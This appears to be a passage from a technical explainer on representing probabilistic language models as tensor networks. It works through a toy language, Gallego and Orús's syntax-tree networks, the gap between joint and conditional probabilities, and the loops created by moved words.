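# Tensor-network representations of probabilistic language models and how they store word dependencies

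## What are a probabilistic language model and a tensor network?

A probabilistic language model assigns a probability to every sequence of words. Speech recognisers, translation programs and chatbots all use such models. A tensor network is a large array of numbers written as a set of small arrays that share indices. Physicists developed tensor networks to describe quantum systems of many particles, and numerical analysts independently arrived at the same constructions (Valverde, García Olaizola and colleagues, 2026, *Quantum-inspired tensor networks in machine learning models*). A table of sentence probabilities is also a very large array, so a tensor network can represent it. In *Language Design as Information Renormalization*, the linguist Ángel Gallego and the physicist Román Orús (2017) proposed that the network for a sentence takes the shape of its syntax tree. Their argument uses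 some vocabulary from probability, linear algebra and grammar, and a toy language of four sentences is enough to introduce nearly all of it.

### The probability of a word sequence

For a vocabulary of V words and texts of n words, a language model is a joint distribution p(w₁, …, wₙ), which assigns a non-negative number to each possible sequence, with all the numbers summing to one. Texts of varying length need a separate distribution for each length, or an end-of-text symbol that fills the unused positions. *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues, 2003) describes learning this joint function as a goal of statistical language modelling. It names the "curse of dimensionality" as the main obstacle, because a sequence the model is used on will probably differ from every sequence in its training text.

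The table grows rapidly with vocabulary size and sentence length. With a vocabulary of ten words and sentences of five words, it has 10⁵, or 100,000, entries. For ten-word sentences, it has 10³⁰ entries with a vocabulary of 1,000 and 10⁵⁰ with a vocabulary of 100,000.

Most models work through the chain rule of probability, which Winn (2016), in *A Neuro Probabilistic Language Model*, writes for word sequences as a product of next-word probabilities:

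p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) · p(w₂ | w₁) · p(w₃ | w₁, w₂) · … · p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

This factorization holds exactly for any distribution, but it needs as many free numbers as the full table. There are Vⁱ⁻¹ possible histories before position i, and each needs V − 1 free numbers because the probabilities sum to 1. Summing over all n positions gives Vⁿ − 1. A model becomes compact only by restricting how the next-word probabilities can depend on the history.

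A transformer, the type of neural network behind current large language models, turns each token of the text so far (a word or a piece of one) into a vector. It then passes the vectors through many layers, in which an operation called attention mixes into each position a weighted average of vectors from that position and earlier ones. A final linear map turns the last position's vector into one score per vocabulary item. The softmax function converts these scores into next-token probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. As the survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues, 2026) explains, a mask inside the attention step excludes later tokens, so each next-token probability is one factor of the chain rule. Multiplying the factors gives the probability of the whole sequence, so a transformer defines all Vⁿ entries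 of the table without listing them.

### A chain of small tensors

Here, a tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices. *Tensor Contraction with ZX Calculus* (Han, 2026) defines it as a function that takes a list of index values and returns a number. A vector has one index and a matrix has two. Many authors call the number of indices the tensor's rank, but "rank" below always means the rank of a matrix, which is its number of linearly independent rows. A distribution over word sequences is a tensor, called the probability tensor, with one index per word position, V values per index, and non-negative entries that sum to one.

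Take a toy language with six words (he, they, often, never, sings, sing) and sentences of exactly three words. Its probability tensor has 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 entries, of which four differ from zero:

| Sentence | Probability |
|---|---|
| he often sings | 0.3 |
| he never sings | 0.3 |
| they often sing | 0.3 |
| they never sing | 0.1 |

The verb must agree with the subject across the adverb, and the choice of adverb depends slightly on the subject.

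Contraction joins two tensors by multiplying their entries and summing over an index they share. Matrix multiplication is a familiar example: P(i, k) = Σⱼ M(i, j) N(j, k), where j is the shared index. A tensor network extends this to any number of tensors. To find one entry of the large tensor, one fixes the outer indices, multiplies the matching entries of all the small tensors, and sums over every setting of the inner indices (Bridgeman and Chubb, 2016, lecture notes *Hand-waving and Interpretive Dance*).

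Three small tensors A, B and C are enough for the toy language:

p(w₁, w₂, w₃) = Σ A(w₁, a) · B(a, w₂, b) · C(b, w₃), summed over a and b

In the usual diagrams, a shape stands for a tensor and a line for an index. A line between two shapes is an index they share, and a line with a free end is an open index, which here stands for a word.

```
A ──a── B ──b── C
│       │       │
w₁      w₂      w₃
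```

The shared indices a and b are the bonds of the network. The number of values a bond can take is its bond dimension, written D (some authors write χ). Here D = 2, so a and b each take the values 1 and 2. The non-zero entries are:

- A(he, 1) = 0.6 and A(they, 2) = 0.4
- B(1, often, 1) = 0.5, B(1, never, 1) = 0.5, B(2, often, 2) = 0.75 and B(2, never, 2) = 0.25
- C(1, sings) = 1 and C(2, sing) = 1

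For "he never sings", the sum runs over four settings of (a, b). Only the setting (1, 1) contributes, and it gives 0.6 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.3. For "he never sing", every setting contains a zero factor, so the probability is zero. The same calculation gives the other entries of the table.

Bond value 1 goes with a singular subject and value 2 with a plural one, and B passes the value on unchanged past the adverb. With D = 1, each bond has only one value and cannot distinguish singular from plural. The sum over bond values then has a single term, so the network reduces to a product of three separate word distributions, which corresponds to what Orús (2018), in *Tensor networks for complex quantum systems*, calls a product state. The product that keeps the toy language's word frequencies gives "he never sing" a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.096, but the true value is zero. In general, the smallest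 dimension that works at a bond equals the rank of a matrix built from the table.

A network with one tensor per word position and a bond between neighbouring tensors is called a matrix product state (MPS), or tensor train. "Matrix product" refers to how the probability is calculated. Once the words are fixed, A becomes a row of D numbers, B a D × D matrix and C a column of D numbers, and their product is the probability.

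Infinitely many chains represent the same table. One can insert any invertible matrix on a bond, followed by its inverse, and absorb the two into the neighbouring tensors without changing any probability. For example, inserting the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) on bond a changes the row for "he" from (0.6, 0) to (0.6, 0.6), and the matrix for "often" to one with rows (0.5, −0.75) and (0, 0.75). The probability of "he often sing" is now −0.45 + 0.45, which is still zero. However, the bond no longer cleanly separates singular from plural subjects, and one entry is negative.

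A chain whose entries are all non-negative can be read as a hidden Markov model (HMM), in which an unseen state moves at random from step to step and emits one word at each step. *Expressive power of tensor-network factorizations for probabilistic modeling* (Glasser, Sweke and colleagues, 2019) shows that every HMM is a non-negative chain whose bond dimension is the number of hidden states. It also proves that any non-negative chain of bond dimension D can be converted to an HMM with at most VD or D² hidden states, whichever is smaller. The original toy chain is an HMM with two states that never switch and with emission probabilities that vary by position. A Born machine rules out negative probabilities in another way, by allowing tensors of any sign and squaring the magnitude of the result.

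### What a chain saves

Each inner tensor in a chain has V × D × D entries, so a chain of n tensors has about nVD² entries. This number grows linearly with sentence length, while the size of the full table grows exponentially.

| V | n | D | Full table, Vⁿ | Chain, about nVD² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 216 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 50 | 10³⁰ | 25 million |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 10⁵⁰ | 10 billion |

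(The toy chain actually holds 48 numbers, because its two end tensors have only one bond each.)

These savings require a small D, which is not guaranteed. Valverde and colleagues describe the standard way to turn an arbitrary tensor into a chain. The method arranges the table as a matrix with the first index as its rows, factors the matrix by singular value decomposition, splits off the first small tensor, and repeats on what remains. This always works, but for a table without special structure the bond dimension multiplies by V at each step until the middle of the sentence, where it reaches V to the power n/2. With 1,000 words and ten positions, the middle bond has dimension 10¹⁵, and the chain is no smaller than the table. Discarding the small singular values compresses the chain, with an error that depends on their combined size. Strong correlation between the two halves of a sequence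 tends to leave many large singular values, in which case a chain with small D is a poor approximation.

### Trees, phrases and grammars

A tree tensor network joins its tensors in a branching pattern with the words at the leaves. For four words it can take the form

p(w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) = Σ L(w₁, w₂, x) · R(w₃, w₄, y) · T(x, y), summed over x and y

so that L handles the first pair of words, R the second pair, and T joins the pairs. The chain is a special case, a tree that takes in one word at a time.

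The tensor network for the toy language can also take a branching form. Contracting B with C over the bond b gives a single tensor E(a, w₂, w₃) for the last two words, with four non-zero entries: E(1, often, sings) = 0.5, E(1, never, sings) = 0.5, E(2, often, sing) = 0.75 and E(2, never, sing) = 0.25. The table is then the sum over a of A(w₁, a) · E(a, w₂, w₃).

Linguists draw trees for a different purpose. A phrase-structure tree shows how the words of one sentence group into phrases, and those into larger phrases, up to the whole sentence. Written with brackets, where S stands for sentence, NP for noun phrase and VP for verb phrase, an example is:

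[S [NP he] [VP [Adverb never] [Verb sings]]]

This tree describes a single sentence, but a tree tensor network with a fixed shape assigns a number to every sequence of a fixed length, including ungrammatical ones.

A probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) puts probabilities on phrase structure. It consists of rules that rewrite a symbol as other symbols or words, and the probability of each rule depends only on the symbol it rewrites. The toy language has a PCFG with two kinds of verb phrase:

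- S → he VP₁ (0.6), or they VP₂ (0.4)
- VP₁ → often sings (0.5), or never sings (0.5); VP₂ → often sing (0.75), or never sing (0.25)

The probability of a derivation is the product of its rule probabilities, so "he never sings" has probability 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, as in the table. When several derivations produce the same sequence of words, the probability of that sequence is the sum of their probabilities.

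The rule probabilities are the entries of A and E, and the two values of the bond a correspond to the symbols VP₁ and VP₂. Summing over a bond therefore adds up the probabilities of derivations that differ in an unseen grammatical symbol. Gallego and Orús start from this correspondence and use one three-index tensor for each MERGE, Noam Chomsky's term for combining two syntactic units into one.

### Loops and the cost of contraction

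A compact network is of little use if computing a probability from it takes exponential time. The order in which its tensors are contracted affects the computation time but not the result, and the network's shape limits how fast even the best order can be.

Once the words are fixed, one can contract a chain from the left end by multiplying a row of D numbers by each D × D matrix in turn. Each word takes about D² multiplications, and one never holds more than D numbers from the part already contracted. Sums over many sentences also take little computation. One can check that all Vⁿ probabilities of a chain sum to 1 by summing each tensor over its own word index and then multiplying the resulting matrices. In the toy language, A becomes (0.6, 0.4), B becomes the identity matrix and C becomes a column of ones, so the product is 1. To find the probability that the second word is "never", whatever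 the other words, one follows the same procedure but sums only A and C, which gives 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.4.

The calculation for a tree is similar and runs from the leaves towards the root. Where two branches meet, a tensor with three bonds combines two lists of D numbers into one, which takes about D³ multiplications. A sentence of n words therefore needs on the order of nD³ multiplications.

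A loop is a closed path along the bonds. In a network with loops, contracting two tensors can leave a new tensor with more bonds than either had, and each additional bond multiplies its size by D. If there is only one loop, one can fix the value of one bond on it, contract the remaining tree, and repeat for each of the D values, which multiplies the computation by at most D. Cutting k separate loops this way can multiply the computation by Dᵏ.

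The number of loops is still a poor guide to how hard a network is to contract. Bridgeman and Chubb give the example of a ladder, two parallel chains joined by rungs. A ladder with 20 rungs has 19 separate loops. Contracting all along the top first leaves a tensor with one open bond per rung, which for D = 10 holds 10²⁰ numbers. Contracting rung by rung never needs a tensor with more than three bonds, or 1,000 numbers, however long the ladder is.

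No contraction order avoids the problem in a square grid. Midway through the calculation, the boundary of the contracted part crosses on the order of √n bonds for a grid of n tensors, and memory grows exponentially with that number. A ten-by-ten grid with D = 10 requires storing something like 10¹⁰ numbers, and doubling the side of the grid squares that count. Orús notes that one cannot contract grids both efficiently and exactly, which is why physicists use approximate methods.

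Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and it distinguishes ladders from grids. A tree has treewidth 1, a single cycle and a ladder of any length both have treewidth 2, and the treewidth of a square grid grows with its side. Markov and Shi proved in *Simulating quantum computation by contracting tensor networks* that the tensor network of a quantum circuit can be contracted in time polynomial in the number of tensors and exponential only in the treewidth. The arrangement of loops therefore matters more than their number when judging whether a network is "almost loop-free".

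*NP-Hardness of Tensor Network Contraction Ordering* (2023) proves that finding the contraction order with the best time complexity is NP-hard for general networks, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case, although an efficient algorithm exists for trees. In practice people use heuristics to find good orders. Contracting a general network is hard even when the best order is known. To show this, Bridgeman and Chubb take any graph, put on each vertex a tensor that equals 1 only if all its indices agree, and put on each edge a tensor that equals 1 only if its two indices differ. If every index has q values, contracting the network counts the ways to colour the vertices with q colours so that no neighbours match. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is NP-complete for three or more colours, so an efficient method for contracting every network would solve a problem that most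 computer scientists believe has no efficient solution.

These statements are about the worst case. Some networks with many loops can be easy to contract because of the numbers in their tensors. Han gives the extreme case of a network where one tensor always evaluates to zero, which makes the whole contraction zero. A loop-free shape is valuable because it guarantees that contraction takes little compute for any entries, provided D stays small.

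### How much one word tells about another

Mutual information measures the dependence between two random quantities X and Y:

I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [ p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y)) ], summed over all x and y

The result is in bits. It is zero when X and Y are independent, and it is larger the more that knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other.

In the toy language, the first and third words determine each other, so their mutual information is 0.6 log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 log₂(1/0.4), or about 0.97 bits. The adjacent first and second words share only about 0.05 bits, because the subject only slightly affects the choice of adverb. Dependence between words therefore doesn't always weaken with distance. In the chain for this language, both bonds and the tensor between them carry the dependence between the first and third words.

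Two-point mutual information, where X and Y are single words a given distance apart, is easily confused with bipartite mutual information, where X is a block of text and Y is the block next to it. Bipartite mutual information can be large even if every pair of single words shares very little information. For example, if two binary symbols are independent fair coin flips and a third records whether they match, any two of the three symbols have zero mutual information. But the first two together determine the third, so the pair shares one bit with it.

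### Networks for a distribution and networks for weights

"Tensor network for a language model" has two unrelated meanings in the literature, which Valverde and colleagues distinguish as native models and compression of existing networks. In a native model, the large array is the probability tensor, each open index is a word position, and a bond links parts of a text.

In the second meaning, the array is a matrix of trained weights inside a neural network. A layer with a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers. An engineer can split each side into three indices of 16 values, since 16 × 16 × 16 = 4,096, and approximate the resulting six-index array with a chain of three tensors. With bond dimension 16, the chain holds 73,728 numbers. Its open indices are pieces of row and column numbers, and its bonds link those pieces, so neither the indices nor the bonds relate directly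 to words or word order. Tarasov and colleagues likewise note that a chain fitted to weights without constraints has the algebraic form of an HMM, but no transition probabilities and no hidden process behind it.

The bond dimensions of a model's weight array and its probability tensor do not determine each other, because attention, the nonlinear layers and the softmax come between the weights and the probabilities. For example, if the final linear map of a transformer is zero, every vocabulary item receives the same score at every position, so the model generates independent, uniformly random words. Its probability tensor is then a chain with D = 1, even if every other weight matrix has full rank.

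## How does a syntax tree become a tensor network?

In Gallego and Orús's network, two indices of each MERGE tensor stand for the units that combine, and the third stands for the phrase they form. The branches of the syntax tree that connect one MERGE to the next become bonds, whose values are grammatical categories such as noun phrase (NP) or verb phrase (VP).

### MERGE as coarse-graining

MERGE combines X and Y into a unit, which Chomsky writes as the set {X, Y}. This unit can be merged again, so a single operation builds phrases of any size. The order of the steps affects the meaning of a phrase such as "old book shop", which is a shop for old books if "old" and "book" merge first, but a book shop that is old if "book" and "shop" merge first.

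In physics, coarse-graining means replacing a detailed description of a system with a simpler one at a larger scale. For a magnet, one might replace each block of neighbouring atoms with a single average magnetic moment, then group the blocks into larger ones. Renormalization combines this step with a change of units, so that the new description has the same form as the old one.

Gallego and Orús interpret MERGE as a coarse-graining step. In their example, they merge the verb "eat" with the noun "pasta", and the next level up keeps only the syntactic information that the result is a verb phrase. Their scale is time, since a phrase takes longer to say than a word.

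A merge sometimes discards information that a later step needs. In the toy language of the previous section, "never sings" goes with "he" and "never sing" with "they". If both become VP, nothing higher in the tree can rule out "he never sing". The grammar avoided this with two categories, VP₁ and VP₂. Gallego and Orús leave out number, gender and case for simplicity, and consider them easy to add. They also leave out meaning, so their model does not exclude Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". Adding any of this information requires more categories, which increases the bond dimension D, the number of categories.

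In *Language Design and Renormalization* (2017), an earlier version of the paper, Gallego and Orús presented MERGE and coarse-graining as equivalent. In the later version, they call the relation an analogy and add that the step to VP loses information about the individual words. They also call their account of long-range correlations a "first intuition", where they had earlier claimed a "mathematical proof from first principles". The tensors and formulas below are the same in both versions.

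### The tensor and the sum over categories

Gallego and Orús define the entry M(α, β, γ) as the joint probability that units α and β merge into γ, so the entries sum to 1 over all three indices. Summing over α and β gives M′(γ), the probability that a merge produces category γ.

Suppose that α and β merge into δ, and δ then merges with γ into μ. In "his old guitar", α and β would be "old" and "guitar", γ would be "his", and δ would be the category of "old guitar". Gallego and Orús add up the possibilities for the intermediate category:

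p(α, β, γ, μ) = Σ M₁(α, β, δ) · M₂(δ, γ, μ), summed over δ

This is a contraction, with δ as the bond. Repeating it up the tree gives what they call a syntactic tensor network.

The indices at the bottom can be words or word categories, and using categories makes the tensors much smaller. With 10,000 words and 30 categories, a tensor that merges two words directly into a category has 10,000 × 10,000 × 30, or 3 billion, entries. A table linking words to categories has only 300,000 entries, and a tensor that merges two categories into a third has 27,000. Gallego and Orús include a word-to-category table in their procedure for estimating the probabilities, although their formula for a sentence uses words as indices.

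### Why some sentences give chains and others trees

"Noam drives the car" has the structure [Noam [drives [the car]]]. The first MERGE joins "the" and "car" into a noun phrase. Each later one adds a single word to the phrase built so far, so the tensors form a line:

```
M₃ ──VP── M₂ ──NP── M₁
│         │        ╱  ╲
Noam    drives   the   car
```

The remaining index of M₃ is fixed to S, for sentence. This network is a matrix product state, except that M₁ holds two words, and one can split M₁ into two tensors.

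In *Weighted and Probabilistic Context-Free Grammars Are Equally Expressive*, Smith and Johnson (2007) describe hidden Markov models (HMMs) as PCFGs whose trees branch only to the right. If the HMM in state a can emit word x and move to state b, the grammar has a rule a → x b with the same probability. Another rule lets the sequence stop. The syntactic network of a language with only right-branching sentences would therefore be an HMM whose hidden states are phrase categories.

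For a branching example, Gallego and Orús use "The man from Boston drives well the car". They chose the unusual word order to make the tree perfectly balanced:

[[[The man] [from Boston]] [[drives well] [the car]]]

Four tensors merge pairs of words, two merge the resulting phrases, and one merges the two larger phrases into a sentence. The upper three tensors have no word indices, so the network is a tree and cannot be redrawn as a chain with one word per tensor without changing the tensors. The path from the first word to the last passes through five tensors, compared with seven in a right-branching sentence of the same length. Gallego and Orús base their explanation of long-range dependence on this difference.

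Both shapes need seven MERGEs for eight words. A binary tree over n words has n − 1 merged units, so a full description of the sentence has 2n − 1 labels, counting the words. Most sentences fall between the two extremes. "The happy cat eats the fish", another example from the paper, branches at the top and has a short chain on each side. Sentences of the same length can therefore have different networks. Some also need an extra bond for a word that has moved from its original position, and this bond closes a loop.

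### "Román plays his guitar" as a product

The sentence "Román plays his guitar" has the same right-branching structure as "Noam drives the car". With invented values for the three entries it needs,

- M₁(his, guitar, NP) = 0.02
- M₂(plays, NP, VP) = 0.05
- M₃(Román, VP, S) = 0.01

the network gives 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

A general network with this shape and 30 categories would require a sum over 900 settings of the two bonds. Here only one setting contributes, because "his" and "guitar" can merge only into a noun phrase, and "plays" and a noun phrase only into a verb phrase. Gallego and Orús regard this as a general fact about language. For example, an adjective and a noun merge into something that behaves as a noun phrase in every context.

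If the inputs of every MERGE determine its output, the words determine the value of every bond in the tree, from the bottom up. The probability of a parsed n-word sentence is then a product of n − 1 tensor entries, without summing over bond values. Gallego and Orús call this "correlated factorization". They also call the tensors diagonal, although that term usually means that entries are non-zero only where all indices are equal. For a ten-word sentence and 30 categories, the product has nine factors, while contracting a general tree would take on the order of 10 × 30³, or 270,000, multiplications.

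The same reasoning applies when a word is missing. In "Román plays his …", the bond above "his" and the missing word must have the value NP, so the entries M₁(his, w, NP) give the relative probabilities of the candidates w. These entries are zero for any word that cannot follow "his" in a noun phrase.

But they are also the same after any other verb that takes a noun phrase. If M₁(his, brother, NP) is 0.03, then "brother" is one and a half times as probable as "guitar", whether the verb is "plays" or "phones". The bond has the value NP in both cases, so it cannot transmit the fact that people play guitars and phone brothers. A grammar could capture this preference only with narrower categories, such as a separate one for noun phrases about instruments.

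### Predicting "drank"

Gallego and Orús compare their model with a 3-gram, which predicts each word from the two before it. Their test case is the word "drank" in "The man John met yesterday drank Japanese whisky". The 3-gram uses only "met yesterday", which gives little information about what the man did. In the syntactic network, "drank" merges with the noun phrase "Japanese whisky" to form a verb phrase, so the relevant entries are M₆(w, NP, VP). Dividing these entries by their sum over w gives the probability of each candidate for the missing word.

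Suppose a collection of text contains "met yesterday" 1,000 times, followed by "in" 200 times and by "drank" once. A 3-gram model then gives "in" a probability of 0.2 and "drank" a probability of 0.001. Suppose also that "drank" is the verb in 500 of the 100,000 verb phrases that consist of a verb and a noun phrase. The syntactic model gives "drank" a probability of 0.005 and excludes "in", because "in" merges with a noun phrase into a prepositional phrase, not a verb phrase.

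This comparison favours the syntactic model, which uses the correct tree and the words after the gap, whereas the 3-gram uses only earlier words. A fairer test would leave "Japanese whisky" out of both models' input. The grammar would then have to account for every way the sentence could continue. If the relative clause has ended with probability 0.5, 60% of verb phrases consist of a verb and a noun phrase, and "drank" begins 0.2% of the other verb phrases, then the probability of "drank" is 0.5 × (0.6 × 0.005 + 0.4 × 0.002) = 0.0019. "In" would also be possible again, since John could have met the man yesterday in Paris.

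With these numbers the grammar still predicts "drank" better than the 3-gram does, because it connects the verb to "the man" across the relative clause. But the numbers are invented, and a real comparison would depend on how often such clauses occur and how well a parser handles them. The syntactic model also makes little use of the words after the gap, even when they are visible, and would give "drank" the same probability before "Japanese poetry".

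### Words with more than one category

Many words belong to several categories, which is a problem for the claim that the inputs of MERGE determine its output. In some cases the rest of the sentence removes the ambiguity. The textbook chapter *Probabilistic Context Free Grammars* has a small grammar in which "saw" can be a verb or a noun phrase. In [astronomers [saw stars]], "saw" can only be a verb, because the grammar has no rule for merging two noun phrases. The probability is still a single product, 0.1 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.18 = 0.0126, with factors for "astronomers", the verb-phrase rule, "saw" and "stars".

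Lecture slides by McCallum (2006), *Probabilistic Context Free Grammars*, include a more serious case, the sentences "Time flies like an arrow" and "Fruit flies like a banana". On the usual readings, "like" and the following noun phrase merge into a prepositional phrase in the first sentence and a verb phrase in the second. The output is therefore not unique unless the input labels "like" as a preposition or verb.

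Even a single sentence with fixed brackets can have two sets of categories. In [I [saw [her duck]]], "her duck" may be a noun phrase (the bird) or a small clause (she ducked). Take these invented rule probabilities, each conditional on the phrase being formed:

- verb phrase: "saw" + noun phrase, 0.02; "saw" + clause, 0.005
- noun phrase: "her duck", 0.001
- clause: "her duck", 0.002

The probability of "saw her duck" as a verb phrase is 0.02 × 0.001 + 0.005 × 0.002 = 0.00003. Both terms contribute, so a single product cannot replace the contraction.

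Gallego and Orús avoid these cases by starting from words that already have category labels. Their claim is therefore about sentences that someone has labelled and parsed, which already resolves much of the ambiguity. More detailed categories also make the claim harder to satisfy. For example, if noun phrases are marked for number, "the sheep" has two possible outputs unless "sheep" is already labelled as singular or plural.

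A sentence can have more than one tree even when each pair of categories has only one possible output. The textbook grammar meets this condition, but it gives "astronomers saw stars with ears" two parses, whose probabilities one must add to get the sentence's probability. Gallego and Orús estimate that finding the tree and multiplying the entries takes order n steps, but the standard CYK parser in McCallum's slides fills an n × n table, which already takes more than that.

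Losing the plain product does not greatly hinder computation. Gallego and Orús consider a hypothetical MERGE with several possible outputs and note that the network would still be efficient to contract.

### Joint probabilities and grammar rules

Gallego and Orús state that using the same tensor M at every position gives a PCFG. But the two kinds of probability differ. M is a joint distribution over inputs and output, whereas Smith and Johnson define a PCFG as a grammar in which the probabilities of the rules for each parent symbol sum to 1. A rule probability is therefore the probability of the two inputs given the phrase they form:

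p(α, β | γ) = M(α, β, γ) / M′(γ)

The difference matters when one multiplies two tensors. The upper tensor already includes the probability that the intermediate category is δ, so if the lower tensor is also a joint distribution, the product includes that probability twice.

The toy language shows the effect. The upper MERGE joins a subject to a verb phrase, with joint probabilities of 0.6 for "he" and VP₁ and 0.4 for "they" and VP₂. The lower MERGE joins an adverb to a verb. Its joint probabilities are 0.3 for "often sings", 0.3 for "never sings", 0.3 for "often sing" and 0.1 for "never sing". Multiplying the matching entries gives the third column of this table:

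| Sentence | True probability | Product of joint entries | Product divided by its total |
|---|---|---|---|
| he often sings | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.346 |
| he never sings | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.346 |
| they often sing | 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.231 |
| they never sing | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.077 |

The products add up to 0.52, which is 0.6² + 0.4². Dividing by 0.52 makes them sum to 1 but does not correct them, because the more common verb phrase still counts twice. Sentences with "he" then have a total probability of 0.69 instead of 0.6. With the conditional probabilities, the lower entries are 0.5, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25, and the products match the true values without rescaling.

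Gallego and Orús call the total, 0.52 here, Z. They introduce it when they use the square roots of the probabilities as a quantum state's amplitudes, whose squares must sum to 1. For a tree T, Z(T) is the sum of the network's values over all word sequences with that tree, which they interpret as the overall probability that the model produces a sentence with tree T. Every sentence in the toy language has the same tree, so Z should be 1. It is 1 with conditional entries but 0.52 with joint ones.

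Using one joint tensor for both positions lowers the total Z further, to 0.13. Half of all merges in the toy language form a verb phrase and half form a sentence, so every entry is half as large. Each additional MERGE introduces another such factor, which makes long sentences look less probable than they are.

Reading M as the probability of the output given the inputs would not help, because if the inputs determine the output, every possible merge has probability 1, and so does every grammatical sentence.

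Even with this mistake, the model is still in the class of PCFGs. Smith and Johnson discuss weighted grammars, whose rules can have any positive weights. When the total weight of all trees is finite, dividing by it gives a probability distribution. They cite proofs by Chi and by Abney, McAllester and Pereira that some PCFG with the same rules gives the same distribution. Chi's method multiplies each rule's weight by the total weights of the symbols it produces and divides by the total weight of its parent. Applying it to the joint entries above changes the rule for "he" to 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.52 = 0.69 and the rule for "they" to 0.31, and returns the verb-phrase rules to their correct values. The resulting PCFG is valid but has the wrong proportion of singular subjects.

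If each bond can have only one value, M′(δ) is 1, so the joint product is correct, but the words on either side of a bond are independent.

Conditional probabilities also fit the physical analogy better. According to Orús, a tree tensor network encodes renormalization if its tensors are isometries, which are maps that preserve lengths and angles. The square roots of the rule probabilities for each parent category form a vector of length 1, because the probabilities sum to 1. If no pair of inputs has two possible outputs, no two vectors have a non-zero entry in the same place, so the vectors are perpendicular and the tensor is an isometry. In the toy language, the vectors are (√0.5, √0.5, 0, 0) for VP₁ and (0, 0, √0.75, √0.25) for VP₂. With the square roots of joint probabilities, the vectors are still perpendicular but have the wrong lengths, so Gallego and Orús need an additional matrix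 factorization to obtain isometries.

A similar problem affects the table that links words to categories. Gallego and Orús propose to fill it with the probability of each category given the word. "Guitar" and "sackbut" would then both be nouns with probability 1, so if the tensors above merge only categories, the model would give "Román plays his sackbut" the same probability as "Román plays his guitar". A PCFG instead uses the probability of the word given its category, which is higher for "guitar" because it is the more common noun.

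### From one tensor to one per position and tree

Gallego and Orús propose estimating the tensors from a treebank, a collection of sentences with their syntax trees, by counting how often each pair of units merges into each category. They distinguish four levels of refinement, according to how much the tensor may vary within and between trees. The last column gives the largest number of tensors for ten-word sentences.

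| Level | Tensors | Assumption dropped | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One for all positions | None | 1 |
| 2 | One per height in the tree | Merges follow the same probabilities at every height | 9 |
| 3 | One per height and place in the sentence | They also do not depend on the place | 45 |
| 4 | One per height, place and tree | They also do not depend on the tree | 43,758 |

Level 1 with conditional probabilities is an ordinary PCFG. Gallego and Orús acknowledge that PCFGs perform worse on average than N-gram models, which they attribute to using the same tensor everywhere. At level 2, a noun phrase near the top of the tree can have different probabilities from one near the bottom. At level 3, probabilities can also differ between the start and the end of a sentence. At level 4, every tree shape has its own set of tensors. Ten words have 4,862 possible binary trees, each with nine MERGEs,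 which gives the number in the table.

Gallego and Orús expect each level to predict better than the one before. This is plausible with unlimited data, since a model with separate tensors can always make them equal. With a real treebank, however, there are fewer examples for estimating each separate tensor. At level 3, the model would have to learn about "his guitar" separately at each position where it can occur. At level 4, twenty-word sentences have about 1.77 billion possible trees, and a treebank of 50,000 sentences can contain at most 50,000 of them. A model based only on counts would have no estimates for the rest. They discuss the memory that so many trees could require, and note that typical sentences are not very long, but do not discuss the shortage of examples.

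They also expect refinement to reduce perplexity, which they define as 2 to the power of the entropy of the model's own distribution. This value is low when the model concentrates its probability on few sentences, whether or not people write those sentences. A model that always produced the same sentence would have a perplexity of 1, the lowest possible value. Researchers normally compare language models using perplexity computed from the probabilities that each model gives to text outside its training data. Gallego and Orús report no trained model at any of the four levels and no measured perplexity, so their paper provides no evidence on whether the more refined tensors would outperform N-grams.

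## How close to loop-free are the networks that sentences need?

A moved word adds a loop to an otherwise tree-shaped network. Gallego and Orús expect the number of loops to be "always quite small" for phrase-structure grammars, but they do not count them.

### Loops from moved words

In "Should Einstein play violin?", the word "should" stands at the front. On Chomsky's analysis it starts between "Einstein" and "play", as in "Einstein should play violin", and moves, leaving behind an unpronounced trace. The verb still depends on it, since "should" goes with "play", "is" with "playing" and "has" with "played". Gallego and Orús therefore link the two positions with an extra bond and, if necessary, two extra tensors, here called P and R:

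```
M₄ ───S─── M₃ ──AuxP── M₂ ──VP── M₁
│          │           │        ╱  ╲
P─Should   Einstein    R     play  violin
└──────────────────────┘
```

M₂ merges the trace with "play violin" into an auxiliary phrase (AuxP), M₃ adds "Einstein", and M₄ adds the front position. The tensors P, M₄, M₃, M₂ and R form a loop.

Sending the extra bond's information through the tree removes the loop. The bond between M₂ and M₃ then has a pair of values, the category AuxP and the identity of the auxiliary, and so does the bond between M₃ and M₄. Gallego and Orús call this fusing the indices. Two bonds of dimension D become one of dimension D², so with 30 categories each fused bond can take 900 values. M₃ grows from 27,000 entries to 30 × 900 × 900, or 24.3 million. However, M₃ passes the auxiliary on unchanged, so at most 810,000 of these entries are nonzero. If the extra bond only has to record which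 of the three verb forms must follow, it needs three values instead of 30, and the fused bonds have dimension 90.

Linguists use the same device in several grammar formalisms, where a phrase's category also records what is missing from the phrase. Yadav, Husain and Futrell (2022) call this mechanism "slash-passing" in *Assessing Corpus Evidence for Formal and Psycholinguistic Constraints on Nonprojectivity*. A fused index is a category of this kind, such as "clause missing a form of *have*".

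A word can also move in several steps. In "Ángel seems to be likely to come today", Ángel is the one coming, so the name starts next to "come" and passes through intermediate positions on its way to the front. Each step adds a link and a loop, but each link covers a different stretch of the tree, so no branch has more than one link alongside it. The fused bonds therefore have dimension D² however many steps there are. If m links ran alongside the same branch, its fused bond would have dimension Dᵐ⁺¹, which is 24.3 million for D = 30 and m = 4.

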